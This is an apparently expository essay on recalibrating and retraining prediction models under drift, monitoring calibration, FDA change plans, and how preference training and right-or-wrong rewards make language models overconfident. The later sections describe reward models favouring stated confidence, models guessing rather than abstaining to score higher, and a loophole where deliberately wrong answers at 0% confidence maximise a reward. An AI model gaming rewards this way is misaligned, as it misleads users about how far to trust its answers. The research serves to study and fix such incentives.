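The number of labels a trained model needs to beat a fixed one varies greatly between tasks. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026), an ordinary text classifier needed 100 to 250 labels to beat Jev at detecting hate speech. At sorting user requests by intent, it needed 2,500 to 5,000 labels on one dataset, and on another it did not clearly beat Jev even with the full training set.

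### When a small update is not enough

Adjusting only the intercept cannot correct concept drift that affects some cases more than others, and it can hide the remaining errors. Suppose a model gives each used car in a group, half of them diesels, a 70% chance of selling within a month. After the city restricts diesels, 40% of the diesels sell within a month, while the rate for petrol cars stays at 70%. The overall rate is now 55%. Adjusting the intercept lowers every prediction to 55%, so the reliability diagram looks perfect, but the model overestimates the chance of selling by 15 points for diesels and underestimates it by 15 points for petrol cars.

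One new parameter for diesels would fix both errors. Developers therefore have options between re-estimating two parameters and re-estimating all of them. They can re-estimate only the weights that the evidence suggests are wrong, or refit everything with a penalty for moving away from the old weights. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guideline for medical studies, notes that simple adjustments work poorly when the effects of predictors differ between the old and new samples. It also repeats the advice to measure a model's performance on new data before updating it.

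A lower AUC does not prove that the weights are out of date. If a clinic starts to see only patients between 60 and 70, the patients' risks become more alike and the AUC falls, even if every predicted probability is still correct. Checking calibration separately at different values of each important feature helps distinguish such a change in the patient mix from concept drift.

A calibration correction fitted before retraining may no longer work afterward. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), after five rounds of retraining, one language model had an expected calibration error of 24.7 points with its old temperature and 5.9 points with a temperature refitted on new labels. Under another training method, the old temperature still worked almost as well as a new one, so the developer has to check whether the old correction still works.

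The transplant and survey studies used logistic models with well under a hundred parameters, so refitting all of them is a modest step. A neural network has far more parameters, but pretraining and regularisation restrict how far they move, so the number of labels per parameter is a poor guide to how much of the network to re-estimate. The evidence for re-estimating the intercept first is strong for small clinical models and encouraging for text classifiers. For large networks, the developer has to compare the options on held-out recent cases.

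### From symptom to update

The table assumes that the labels come from a random sample of recent cases and that the developer holds some back to test the update.

| What the audit finds | Least sufficient update | New parameters | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept near 0 and slope near 1, with narrow intervals, and no group badly off | Leave alone | 0 | Nothing further until the next audit |
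| Intervals too wide to tell | Leave alone and collect more labels | 0 | Number of events as well as number of cases |
| Intercept clearly off, slope near 1, ranking unchanged | Adjust the intercept | 1 | Shift is larger than its standard error |
| Slope clearly off, ranking unchanged | Adjust intercept and slope | 2 | Slope stays near 1 on the labels kept back |
| Intercept and slope fine, but the curve bends away from the diagonal | Isotonic regression, pooled over similar sites | Many | Enough cases at each level of confidence |
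| Calibrated overall, but one group is too high or too low | Separate offset for that group | 1 per group | Enough events inside the group |
| AUC lower, but calibration good within every group | Leave alone | 0 | Whether the cases have become more alike |
| AUC lower, and errors differ across several features | Refit, with a pull towards the old weights | q + 1 | Beats intercept adjustment on the labels kept back |
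| Errors depend on something the model does not use | Add that predictor and refit | q + m + 1 | Predictor is available at the time of prediction |

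## When to update the model

The timing of an update matters as well as its size, because an update that repairs a drifted model only adds noise to one that is still calibrated. Some frozen models need correcting within a few years, while others stay calibrated for much longer, and developers can rarely tell in advance which kind they have.

### Whether frozen models get worse

EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of death from heart surgery, is the best-documented case of decay. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died in hospital and the score predicted 5.6%. By the end, mortality had fallen to 2.8%, but the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. The factor by which the score overestimated deaths had grown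 from 1.4 to 2.7.

Predicted mortality rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Actual mortality fell, probably because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers 15 years of a national series, found both trends in patients over 80. Their mortality halved, to 4.4% in the last year, while their average EuroSCORE stayed high. The score's AUC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no clear decline, so a hospital that tracked only how well the score ranked patients by risk would have missed the growing gap between predicted and actual mortality. According to Jenkins and colleagues, the replacement, EuroSCORE II, came 13 years after the original.

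More flexible models can drift in the same way. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a 2017 study by Davis and colleagues, who used 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals to train several types of model, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, to predict kidney injury. They tested the models on data up to 2012. The AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk as the injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. *Validation is not enough* reports that calibration also worsened before discrimination did in several clinical AI systems after deployment.

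However, Simon, Cruz and colleagues (2023) found that one model's performance barely changed over time. The model predicts self-harm in the 90 days after a mental health visit, and its developers fitted it to visits from 2009 to mid-2015. On about 13.1 million visits from late 2015 to 2019, its AUC was between 0.840 and 0.849, compared with 0.851 originally. Its calibration was also similar, even though the health systems were introducing suicide prevention programmes at the time. Simon and colleagues also fitted a new model to each year's visits, with AUCs from 0.790 to 0.853, so yearly refitting would have gained almost nothing.

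A single update schedule would therefore not have suited both models. EuroSCORE needed correcting long before 2012, while annual refits of the self-harm model would have been wasted work. It makes more sense to schedule the audits and use their results to decide whether to update.

How often to audit depends on how fast the model drifts and how many outcomes arrive. EuroSCORE's error grew by roughly 0.07 log-odds a year. With about 30,000 operations a year, the standard error of the calibration intercept is around 0.035, so national data would reveal a year's drift. A single hospital with 1,000 operations a year has a standard error of nearly 0.2, so about five years of drift would have to build up before it could distinguish the change from chance using one year of outcomes. Small sites should therefore pool their audits, because auditing more often would not help them.

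### Schedules, triggers and continuous learning

Organisations that do update their models mostly follow one of four policies:

- **Fixed schedule.** The team retrains at set intervals. The developers of QRISK, the British cardiovascular model, update it every year.
- **Error trigger.** The team retrains when the share of wrong answers over a recent window passes a limit.
- **Drift detector.** The team retrains when a statistical test finds that the error rate has changed.
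- **Continuous adjustment.** The model changes slightly after every new outcome.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared these policies in 3,933 simulated runs. The main test used artificial streams of 10,000 cases in which the relation between case and outcome changed halfway through. The change was abrupt, gradual over 1,000 cases, or recurring, with the relation switching back and forth every 1,000 cases. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. In the main runs, each new model replaced the old one after a delay of 11 to 520 cases.

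The table gives accuracy after the change, in percent, for models that stayed frozen between retrains.

| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error trigger | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| Drift detector | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never retrain | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

The fixed schedule performed best under abrupt and gradual drift, by 9 to 16 points. Under recurring drift, both triggers outperformed it because they tended to fire soon after each switch, but their lead could be due to chance.

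The error trigger did badly mainly because it used up its retrains too early. It fired when more than 27% of the last 200 answers were wrong, and the normal error rate was 23.8%. In a window of that size, the error rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, so more than a tenth of windows would exceed 27% even without drift. When new models took effect quickly, the trigger used all its retrains before the drift began.

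Longer delays helped the error trigger. It could not fire again while a retrain was under way, so it had some retrains left to use after the drift. Under abrupt drift, its accuracy rose from 49.3% with the short delay to 71.7% with the long one, about the same as the fixed schedule's. Dasari's results are therefore stronger evidence against triggers with a tight limit on retrains and no minimum gap between them than against triggers in general. A schedule with a few extra retrains reserved for alarms might do better than either method, but Dasari did not test one.

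The drift detector, a standard method called ADWIN, had the opposite problem and used only 30% of its retrains. It compares older and newer stretches of recent results and signals only when the difference is too large to be chance. Gradual drift rarely produced such a difference.

Fixed schedules can fail too if retraining takes longer than the interval between retrains. With 20 retrains planned at intervals of 500 cases and a delay of 520 cases, every second retrain had to be skipped.

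**The retraining policy made almost no difference once the model learned from every example.** On the artificial streams, accuracy was about 77% under every policy, including never doing a full retrain, compared with an average of 66% for the fixed schedule with frozen models. None of 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference large enough to matter in practice. Dasari found the same on two real datasets, of network attacks and loan defaults, to which he had added artificial drift. On the loan data, full retraining did slightly worse than never retraining, because each retrain discarded what the model had learned earlier and used only a small recent sample.

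These results come from a simple linear model that received every correct answer immediately. Larger networks may behave differently, and few organisations learn outcomes so quickly. Every stream also contained a large change, which favours policies that are certain to retrain, whereas those policies would have had little to correct in the self-harm model.

Dasari also measured accuracy rather than calibration, and accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse. EuroSCORE gives most patients a risk well below 50%, so as a yes-or-no classifier it predicts that nearly everyone will survive. Its error rate is then close to the death rate, which fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. A trigger based on error rate would not have fired at any point in the decade, even though EuroSCORE's overestimate of risk nearly doubled.

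### Weighing the cost of a retrain

None of these triggers considers what a retrain costs or how much it will gain. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put both into one formula. Over T periods, the total cost in units of error is

α · (number of retrains) + Σ (error rate in each period), where α = c / (eN).

Here c is the cost of one retrain, e is the cost of one mistake and N is the number of predictions per period. Suppose a retrain costs £20,000, a mistake costs £10 and the model makes 10,000 predictions a month. Then α = 0.2, and a retrain pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by 4 percentage points for five months.

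Regol and colleagues also prove a limit on how many retrains can be worthwhile. Let L be the largest difference in error rate between models trained on consecutive periods' data when both face the same cases. The best schedule then has at most

T − √(α / L)

retrains. With α = 0.2, 12 months to plan for and L = 0.001, this gives 12 − 14.1, which is below zero, so the team should not retrain at all that year. With L = 0.01, the limit is seven. That is only a ceiling, and the best number may be much lower.

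To choose retraining dates, their method fits a simple regression to the past performance of earlier models and uses it to forecast how well the current model and possible replacements will do. It retrains if a cautious estimate of the total cost is lower with retraining than without. The method had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets.

On electricity price data with a high retraining cost (α = 0.9), the method retrained 0.1 times per run on average, at a cost of 2.69. The best possible schedule, worked out with knowledge of the future, had a cost of 2.68. ADWIN at its stricter setting retrained once on average, at a cost of 3.27. With a low retraining cost (α = 0.1), the method retrained 2.5 times at a cost of 2.24, while the best schedule retrained 5.6 times at a cost of 1.93. ADWIN still retrained only once because it cannot account for retraining cost.

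These experiments also measured only accuracy. The formula works with other measures of loss, so a team that needs accurate probabilities could replace the error rate with the Brier score. The team can also use a different c for each kind of update. Adjusting an intercept takes minutes, whereas a full refit may need weeks of checking, so the intercept is worth adjusting more often.

### Monitoring calibration itself

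*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) adapts the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a tool from factory quality control. The chart requires only the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so a hospital can use it on a model whose internals it cannot see.

The chart compares two explanations of each outcome. Under one, the stated probability p is correct. Under the other, the correct value is

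g(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

This is the familiar calibration line, with ln δ as the intercept and γ as the slope. The user chooses the values of δ and γ that would be important to detect, such as δ = 1/2 for a model that overstates the odds by a factor of two. After each case, the chart adds the logarithm of how much better the second explanation fits:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + W_t), where W_t = ln(probability of the outcome under g(p) / its probability under p).

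Suppose a surgical model predicts a 20% risk of death for each patient, and the chart uses δ = 1/2, so that g(p) is 11.1%. Each survivor adds ln(0.889 / 0.8) = 0.105 to the sum, and each death subtracts 0.588. If the true risk is 20%, 100 patients change the sum by −3.3 on average, and the chart stays near zero. If the true risk is 11.1%, 100 patients add 2.8 on average, and the sum climbs.

The software sets the alarm limit by simulating thousands of sets of outcomes as if the stated probabilities were correct, then choosing the limit that produces false alarms at a chosen rate. In one set of tests, Franck and colleagues allowed a 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each step. Calibrated predictions then ran for 205 to 234 steps on average before a false alarm. When the true odds were double or half the stated ones, or the slope was 2 or 1/2, the chart raised an alarm after an average of 28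 to 43 cases.

Most users would need to wait longer than this. A busy hospital could not tolerate a false alarm every 200 cases, and a stricter limit also delays real alarms. The simulated probabilities were also spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a patient with a 3% risk provides only about a sixth as much information about a shift in the odds as the average simulated case.

Franck and colleagues also tried the chart on a network that distinguishes vehicles from animals. They left birds and aeroplanes out of both training and recalibration. The chart gave no signal during 3,500 images without birds or aeroplanes, then signalled 33 images after they began to make up half of the stream. A new kind of case that arrived only occasionally would take longer to detect.

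Detection also depends on the direction of the error. In that test, the charts for predictions that were too extreme or too low raised an alarm, but the charts for predictions that were too moderate or too high did not. A team that doesn't know how its model will fail should run all four charts and allow for the extra false alarms.

An alarm does not show what caused it, so Franck and colleagues advise finding out what has changed before recalibrating. Someone may have replaced the model without recalibrating it, or a new kind of case may have appeared, which a single correction to all the probabilities cannot fix. People may also have acted on the model's predictions and prevented some of the events it predicted.

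### When outcomes arrive late

A calibration chart can include a case only once its outcome is known. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans a month and predicts default within a year. If the relation between applicants and defaults changes on 1 March, the bank won't have complete outcomes for the first affected loans until the following March. By then it will have made about 12,000 loans using outdated probabilities, and the chart will still take time to signal.

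Incomplete outcomes can also cause a false alarm. A default is known as soon as it happens, but a loan counts as repaid only after the full year. If the bank adds each outcome to the chart as it arrives, the first results from every month's loans are all defaults, and a calibrated model seems to underestimate the risk badly. The bank should wait until all of a month's loans are a year old, or also predict an earlier outcome, such as a missed payment within three months. A change in the early outcome is a useful warning, though early outcomes and defaults don't always change together.

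Input checks are faster, but they often raise alarms for harmless changes. In a collection of card transactions that Dasari considered using, 190 of 428 features had shifted significantly, but the model's performance did not consistently get worse. A team that retrained on every input shift would have retrained unnecessarily. Input checks also miss pure concept drift.

Faults in the data supply may be a better early sign. *Validation is not enough* found that missing inputs, late data and changes in which features were available often came before a loss of calibration, and were more closely associated with it than changes in the patients were. Engineers can also investigate and repair a sudden rise in missing values on the same day, without retraining the model.

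### Adjusting after every case

When outcomes arrive quickly, a system can correct itself after each one. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, does this for sets of answers rather than probabilities.

Ordinary conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Suppose an image classifier gave the correct class a probability of at least 15% in 90% of old labelled cases. For a new image, the system lists every class that meets this threshold, perhaps "cat or fox". This works if new cases resemble the old ones. When the data shifts, the right answer may be missing from far more than 10% of the sets.

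The adaptive version changes the miss rate that the system aims for, α(t), after every outcome:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss),

where α is the miss rate the user wants, miss is 1 if the right answer was outside the set and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size, unrelated to the slope in the CUSUM chart. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.009 and makes the next set larger or leaves it the same. A hit raises α(t) by 0.001. The two balance when there is one miss for every nine hits. If a shift raises the miss rate to 30%, α(t) falls by an average of 0.002 per case, so it takes about 25 cases to go from 0.10 to 0.05.

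The method guarantees the long-run miss rate without any assumption about how the data change. Adding up all the updates over T cases gives

average miss rate − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT).

α(t) can't drift far outside the range 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the system lists every possible answer and can't miss, so α(t) rises again. If it goes above 1, the system lists no answers and always misses, so α(t) falls. With the values above and α(1) = 0.1, the average miss rate after T cases is therefore within 0.91 / (0.01 × T) of the target, which is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 points after 10,000.

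**The guarantee covers only the average over a long run.** The system can miss 20% of the time at one hospital and never at another, and still meet a 10% target if each sends half the cases. It can also miss often in the weeks after a shift and make up for it later with sets that are too large to be useful. In principle, it could meet the target by listing every answer nine times out of ten and none the tenth time. A larger γ speeds up the response but makes the size of the sets fluctuate more. The method doesn't change the model's probabilities, so a stated 90% is no more reliable than before.

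Models that change continuously are also harder to audit. Jenkins and colleagues point out that each version can be tested only on the next case, and that a patient whose health hasn't changed can get a different risk estimate from one day to the next. They suggest evaluating the updating system as a whole by recording every prediction before its outcome is known and scoring the full record.

### Testing, releasing and reversing an update

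A team that updates less often can test each new version before anyone relies on it. The fairest test is to run the old and new models on the same fresh labelled cases. Suppose that on 2,000 cases the old model has a Brier score of 0.120 and the new one 0.115, each with a standard error of about 0.0045. This difference could easily be due to chance if the models were tested on separate samples. Testing both on the same cases cancels out much of the chance variation. If the difference per case has a standard deviation of 0.06, the average difference has a standard error of 0.0013, which is small enough to make the improvement of 0.005 clear.

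Beating the old model isn't enough if the old model has drifted badly. Almost any update would have beaten EuroSCORE in 2011. The team should therefore also set fixed limits in advance, such as the youth survey study's limits on the calibration intercept and slope, and apply them to subgroups too.

After the release, the old model can keep running in the background on the same cases. If the new version's calibration chart signals a problem, the team can then see immediately whether rolling back to the old version would help. The saved copy of the old version must include its recalibration. A rollback may not help, because the old version still has the fault that prompted the update. It also doesn't correct decisions that people have already made using the faulty probabilities, so the team needs a record of which version produced each prediction.

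In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer gets approval for specified future changes along with the original device, and can then make them without applying again. According to the FDA's August 2025 guidance, the plan should include a description of the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

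The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024) says the plan should state what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, observed drift or a set date. The manufacturer should keep the test data away from the people developing the update and define the acceptance criteria in advance. If an update fails the criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it must record the failure and must not release the update.

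The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original device. Comparing with the original prevents a slow decline. If a rule allowed each update to lower the AUC by up to 0.01 from the previous version, six updates could lower it by 0.06 without breaking the rule.

The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can propose other approaches that satisfy the law. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, a significant change outside it will probably need a new application. In the guidance, the FDA also asks manufacturers to state which performance measures they will use. The AUC does not measure calibration, so these measures should include the calibration intercept and slope.

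These plans assume that the manufacturer controls when its model changes, which may not be true of a device built on another company's language model. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper sets no new rules, but according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it raises the possibility that manufacturers will need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own.

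## How preference training changes a language model's confidence

Chatbots are trained partly on people's preferences between replies. Unlike the outcomes a hospital uses to update a risk score, these preferences can't show that stated probabilities were wrong. In experiments with small language models, preference training tends to raise stated confidence, sometimes to nearly 100% on every question. Calibration then improves only if accuracy rises more than confidence does.

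### From raters' choices to higher confidence

Developers usually build a chatbot in four steps:

1. **Pretraining.** The model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The result is a base model.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns to imitate example answers.
3. **Reward modelling.** Raters choose between pairs of answers, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, whose scores predict their choices.
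4. **Optimisation.** A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves.

Base models are often well calibrated. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining. If rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the loss, training has not reached a minimum and will keep adjusting them. Image classifiers also minimise cross-entropy but still become overconfident, probably because they are trained on the same images many times. Pretraining passes over most text only once or a few times, which gives the model less opportunity to memorise it. The paper's argument covers only a weak form of calibration, at a single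 threshold, so it does not guarantee a low expected calibration error (ECE).

The last two steps replace cross-entropy with the reward model's score. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this bias. Omitting "I think" can then raise an answer's score without making it more likely to be right.

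Optimisation can raise confidence even when raters have no such bias. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its earlier version. With two possible answers, A and B, the best the model can do under this penalty is

new log-odds of A = old log-odds of A + (score of A − score of B) / β.

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 60%, A is right in 60% of such cases, and raters also prefer A in 60% of comparisons. The scores then differ by 0.41, the logit of 0.6. With β = 0.2, training raises the log-odds of A from 0.41 to 2.43, a probability of 92%. The model was calibrated before training and is now overconfident by 32 points, even though the raters' preference rate matched its original probability.

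In this example, training multiplies the log-odds by six, so a temperature of 6 would reverse the change exactly. That works only because the raters' preferences match the model's probabilities before training. If raters reward answers that sound confident or agree with them on some subjects, and true answers on others, no single temperature can undo the effect.

### The first measurements

Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) briefly tests a model trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless. The model's token probabilities looked very miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed them on several tasks. Most of the miscalibration was therefore the kind of sharpening in the example above. The paper warns that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't correct.

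OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with four options, and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning. The model's knowledge had hardly changed overall. It averaged 73.7% on a separate set of exams before reinforcement learning and 74.0% after, although some individual scores changed more. Its score on a law school admission test rose from 67.0% to 72.0%, and its score on a maths test fell from 91.4% to 86.2%.

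Both tests used token probabilities, which most chatbot users never see. They are more likely to see a stated percentage or a phrase such as "I'm certain".

### Reward models that favour stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer common-sense questions and then state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. The ratings varied before preference training, but afterwards nearly all were near the top of the scale.

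To find out why, Leng and colleagues made two copies of the same answer and added a confidence rating of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when raters had rejected the answer. A language model can therefore increase its reward just by stating a higher confidence rating.

They then trained models with about seven and eight billion parameters. The table gives accuracy / ECE for Llama3-8B answering without step-by-step reasoning. In ordinary PPO, the model never had to state its confidence during training. In the next column, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence statement, and the ordinary reward model scored the whole reply. The last column shows one of their remedies.

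| Question set | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with stated confidence | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 87.3 / 9.3 | 91.1 / 6.8 | 90.4 / 9.6 | 90.6 / 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.8 / 20.8 | 76.4 / 17.3 | 77.5 / 22.2 | 77.0 / 4.6 |
| Professional knowledge | 48.0 / 43.1 | 50.5 / 40.8 | 50.1 / 49.5 | 48.0 / 33.2 |
| Object counting | 48.3 / 50.5 | 49.1 / 50.8 | 50.3 / 49.7 | 50.9 / 44.1 |
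| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 41.1 / 46.1 | 46.5 / 42.5 | 44.1 / 54.8 | 44.6 / 34.9 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 12.2 / 86.1 | 11.0 / 88.4 | 10.5 / 89.5 | 10.5 / 80.3 |

Ordinary PPO lowered this model's ECE on four of the six question sets, although Leng and colleagues describe it as harmful to calibration. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, its average confidence rose slightly on all six sets, and its ECE fell on four of them because accuracy rose by more than confidence did. Ordinary PPO changed the ECE of the other model, Mistral-7B, by less than two points in either direction.

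The effect was much clearer when the reward model's input included the stated confidence. By the same calculation, Llama3-8B's average confidence was then between 98.8% and 100% on every set, although its accuracy ranged from 10% to 90%. Users can't work out which answers to check from a confidence score that is always close to 100%.

The remedy in the last column first scores the answer without its confidence rating and compares that score with a running average:

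reward = score + 2 · (score − average score) · (confidence − 0.5).

Rewarding high confidence on answers that score above average, and penalizing it on answers that score below average, greatly reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on science and common-sense questions but left errors of 33 to 80 points on the other four sets.

The formula has two weaknesses. It treats answers that raters would like as correct, and its bonus grows linearly with confidence. If a good score would add as much as a bad score would subtract, the model maximizes its expected bonus by reporting 100% confidence in any answer that is more likely than not to score well, whether the true chance is 55% or 95%.

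Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) later tested Leng and colleagues' two remedies on trivia questions in *Rewarding Doubt* and found little benefit from either. The ECE was 32.6 points with one remedy and 36.1 with the other, compared with 34.6 for a similar model that they simply asked for its confidence.

### Evidence on newer models

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats the claim that instruction tuning and preference training hurt calibration even when they improve accuracy. It cites the GPT-4 report for this, so part of the case against current training still rests on evidence from a 2023 model.

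*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own output than when it comes from the user. Some of the overconfidence therefore comes from the conversation format, which is another reason to keep the prompt fixed between audits.

Fine-tuning can also improve calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) measured models that handle both images and text before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy and average confidence both rose, and calibration improved more often than it worsened. This fine-tuning taught the models to follow instructions and did not use preferences, so the result is stronger evidence against a general rule that later training worsens calibration than against the specific problem with reward models.

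*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that, after preference training, models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. If one of these measures has become unreliable, a developer should therefore test the other before giving up on the model's confidence.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Even a perfectly calibrated base model can make many errors. If it has never seen a person's birthday, it may spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, which is calibrated, but any date it gives will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts like birthdays, a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of all birthdays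 wrong.

A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If an answer has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns whenever p is above 0.

For example, a model might know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it admits what it doesn't know, it scores 60. If it guesses, on average it scores 64 and gives 36 wrong answers. Guessing would rank it higher on a leaderboard.

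Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading. Only one, WildBench, could give partial credit for admitting uncertainty, and its scoring guide might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing false statements.

They propose that each question state a confidence target t and that each wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

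p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, each error costs 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but that penalty corresponds to a target of 67%.) In the example above, the guessing model would now score 64 − 3 × 36 = −44, while the cautious one would still score 60.

An auditor can use the same method on a model that never states a percentage. The auditor asks the questions at several confidence targets and checks whether the model answers when its chance of being right is above the target and abstains when it is below. Kalai and colleagues call this property behavioural calibration.

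Kalai and colleagues show what benchmark grading rewards, but not how much overconfidence it has caused. Benchmarks influence developers' choices, but developers also care about how users react to false statements. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that preference training has reduced some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Right-or-wrong grading affects a model more directly when developers use it as the training reward, as they often do for mathematics and programming. These verifiable rewards count as corrections, but they don't teach calibration, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, whatever confidence the model states.

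### Rewarding an honest probability

A developer can fix this by making the reward depend on the stated probability as well as the answer. Let q be the model's stated confidence, let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the true chance that it is right. The reward −(q − y)² is the Brier score with a minus sign. Its expected value is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

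Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is highest, at zero, when q = p, so the Brier score is proper. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 100% scores −0.30 on average, stating 50% scores −0.25, and stating 70% scores −0.21.

This reward alone has a loophole. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence gets the best possible score, zero. Damani and colleagues therefore add a point for a correct answer:

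reward = y − (q − y)².

With q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. A deliberately wrong answer still earns zero, which is now worse than an honest attempt. The reward does not encourage the model to abstain, because even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model states its confidence as 10%.

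Some proper scoring rules fail when combined with a reward for correct answers. The logarithmic score, for example, is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence, so it has no lower limit. If the developer adds one point for a correct answer, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right would score higher on average by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

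### Results inside and outside the training subject

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. In a second experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested each model on its training subject and on other question sets, such as trivia, common sense and graduate-level science.

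One alternative was to use the right-or-wrong reward and then train a second language model to predict which answers were right. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy, same subject | ECE, same subject | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HotpotQA* | | | | |
| None (base model) | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
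| The same, with a second model for confidence | 63.0 | 7 | 53.9 | 24 |
| Right-or-wrong plus Brier reward | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |
| *Mathematics* | | | | |
| None (base model) | 56.1 | 39 | 47.8 | 45 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 72.9 | 26 | 52.5 | 49 |
| The same, with a second model for confidence | 72.9 | 10 | 52.5 | 33 |
| Right-or-wrong plus Brier reward | 72.7 | 10 | 50.9 | 25 |

In this table, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 53 to 37 points. Damani and colleagues say in their summary that it hurts calibration, but the table shows this only on other subjects. The model trained this way, with a right-or-wrong reward, seems to have stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer. A model that always states 100% has a Brier score equal to its error rate, and this model's Brier score was 0.37 when 37% of its answers were wrong. Its ECE fell on HotpotQA because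 its accuracy rose by 23 points. On other subjects, accuracy barely changed, so the higher confidence increased the calibration error.

Adding the Brier score to the reward nearly eliminated the ECE on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by one point. It also helped on other subjects, but the ECE there was still 21 or 25 points, which is too high to rely on the stated probabilities. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, so their probabilities added up to more than 100%.

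The stated confidence of the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward ranked right and wrong answers no better than chance (AUC 0.50), so recalibration could not have fixed it. The model's token probabilities were more informative, with an AUC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly above the 0.69 for the new method's stated confidence. A calibrator fitted to those probabilities with a few hundred labels might have achieved much of the improvement on HotpotQA, but the main comparison does not include one. On other subjects, the new method ranked answers better, with an AUC of 0.68 against 0.60.

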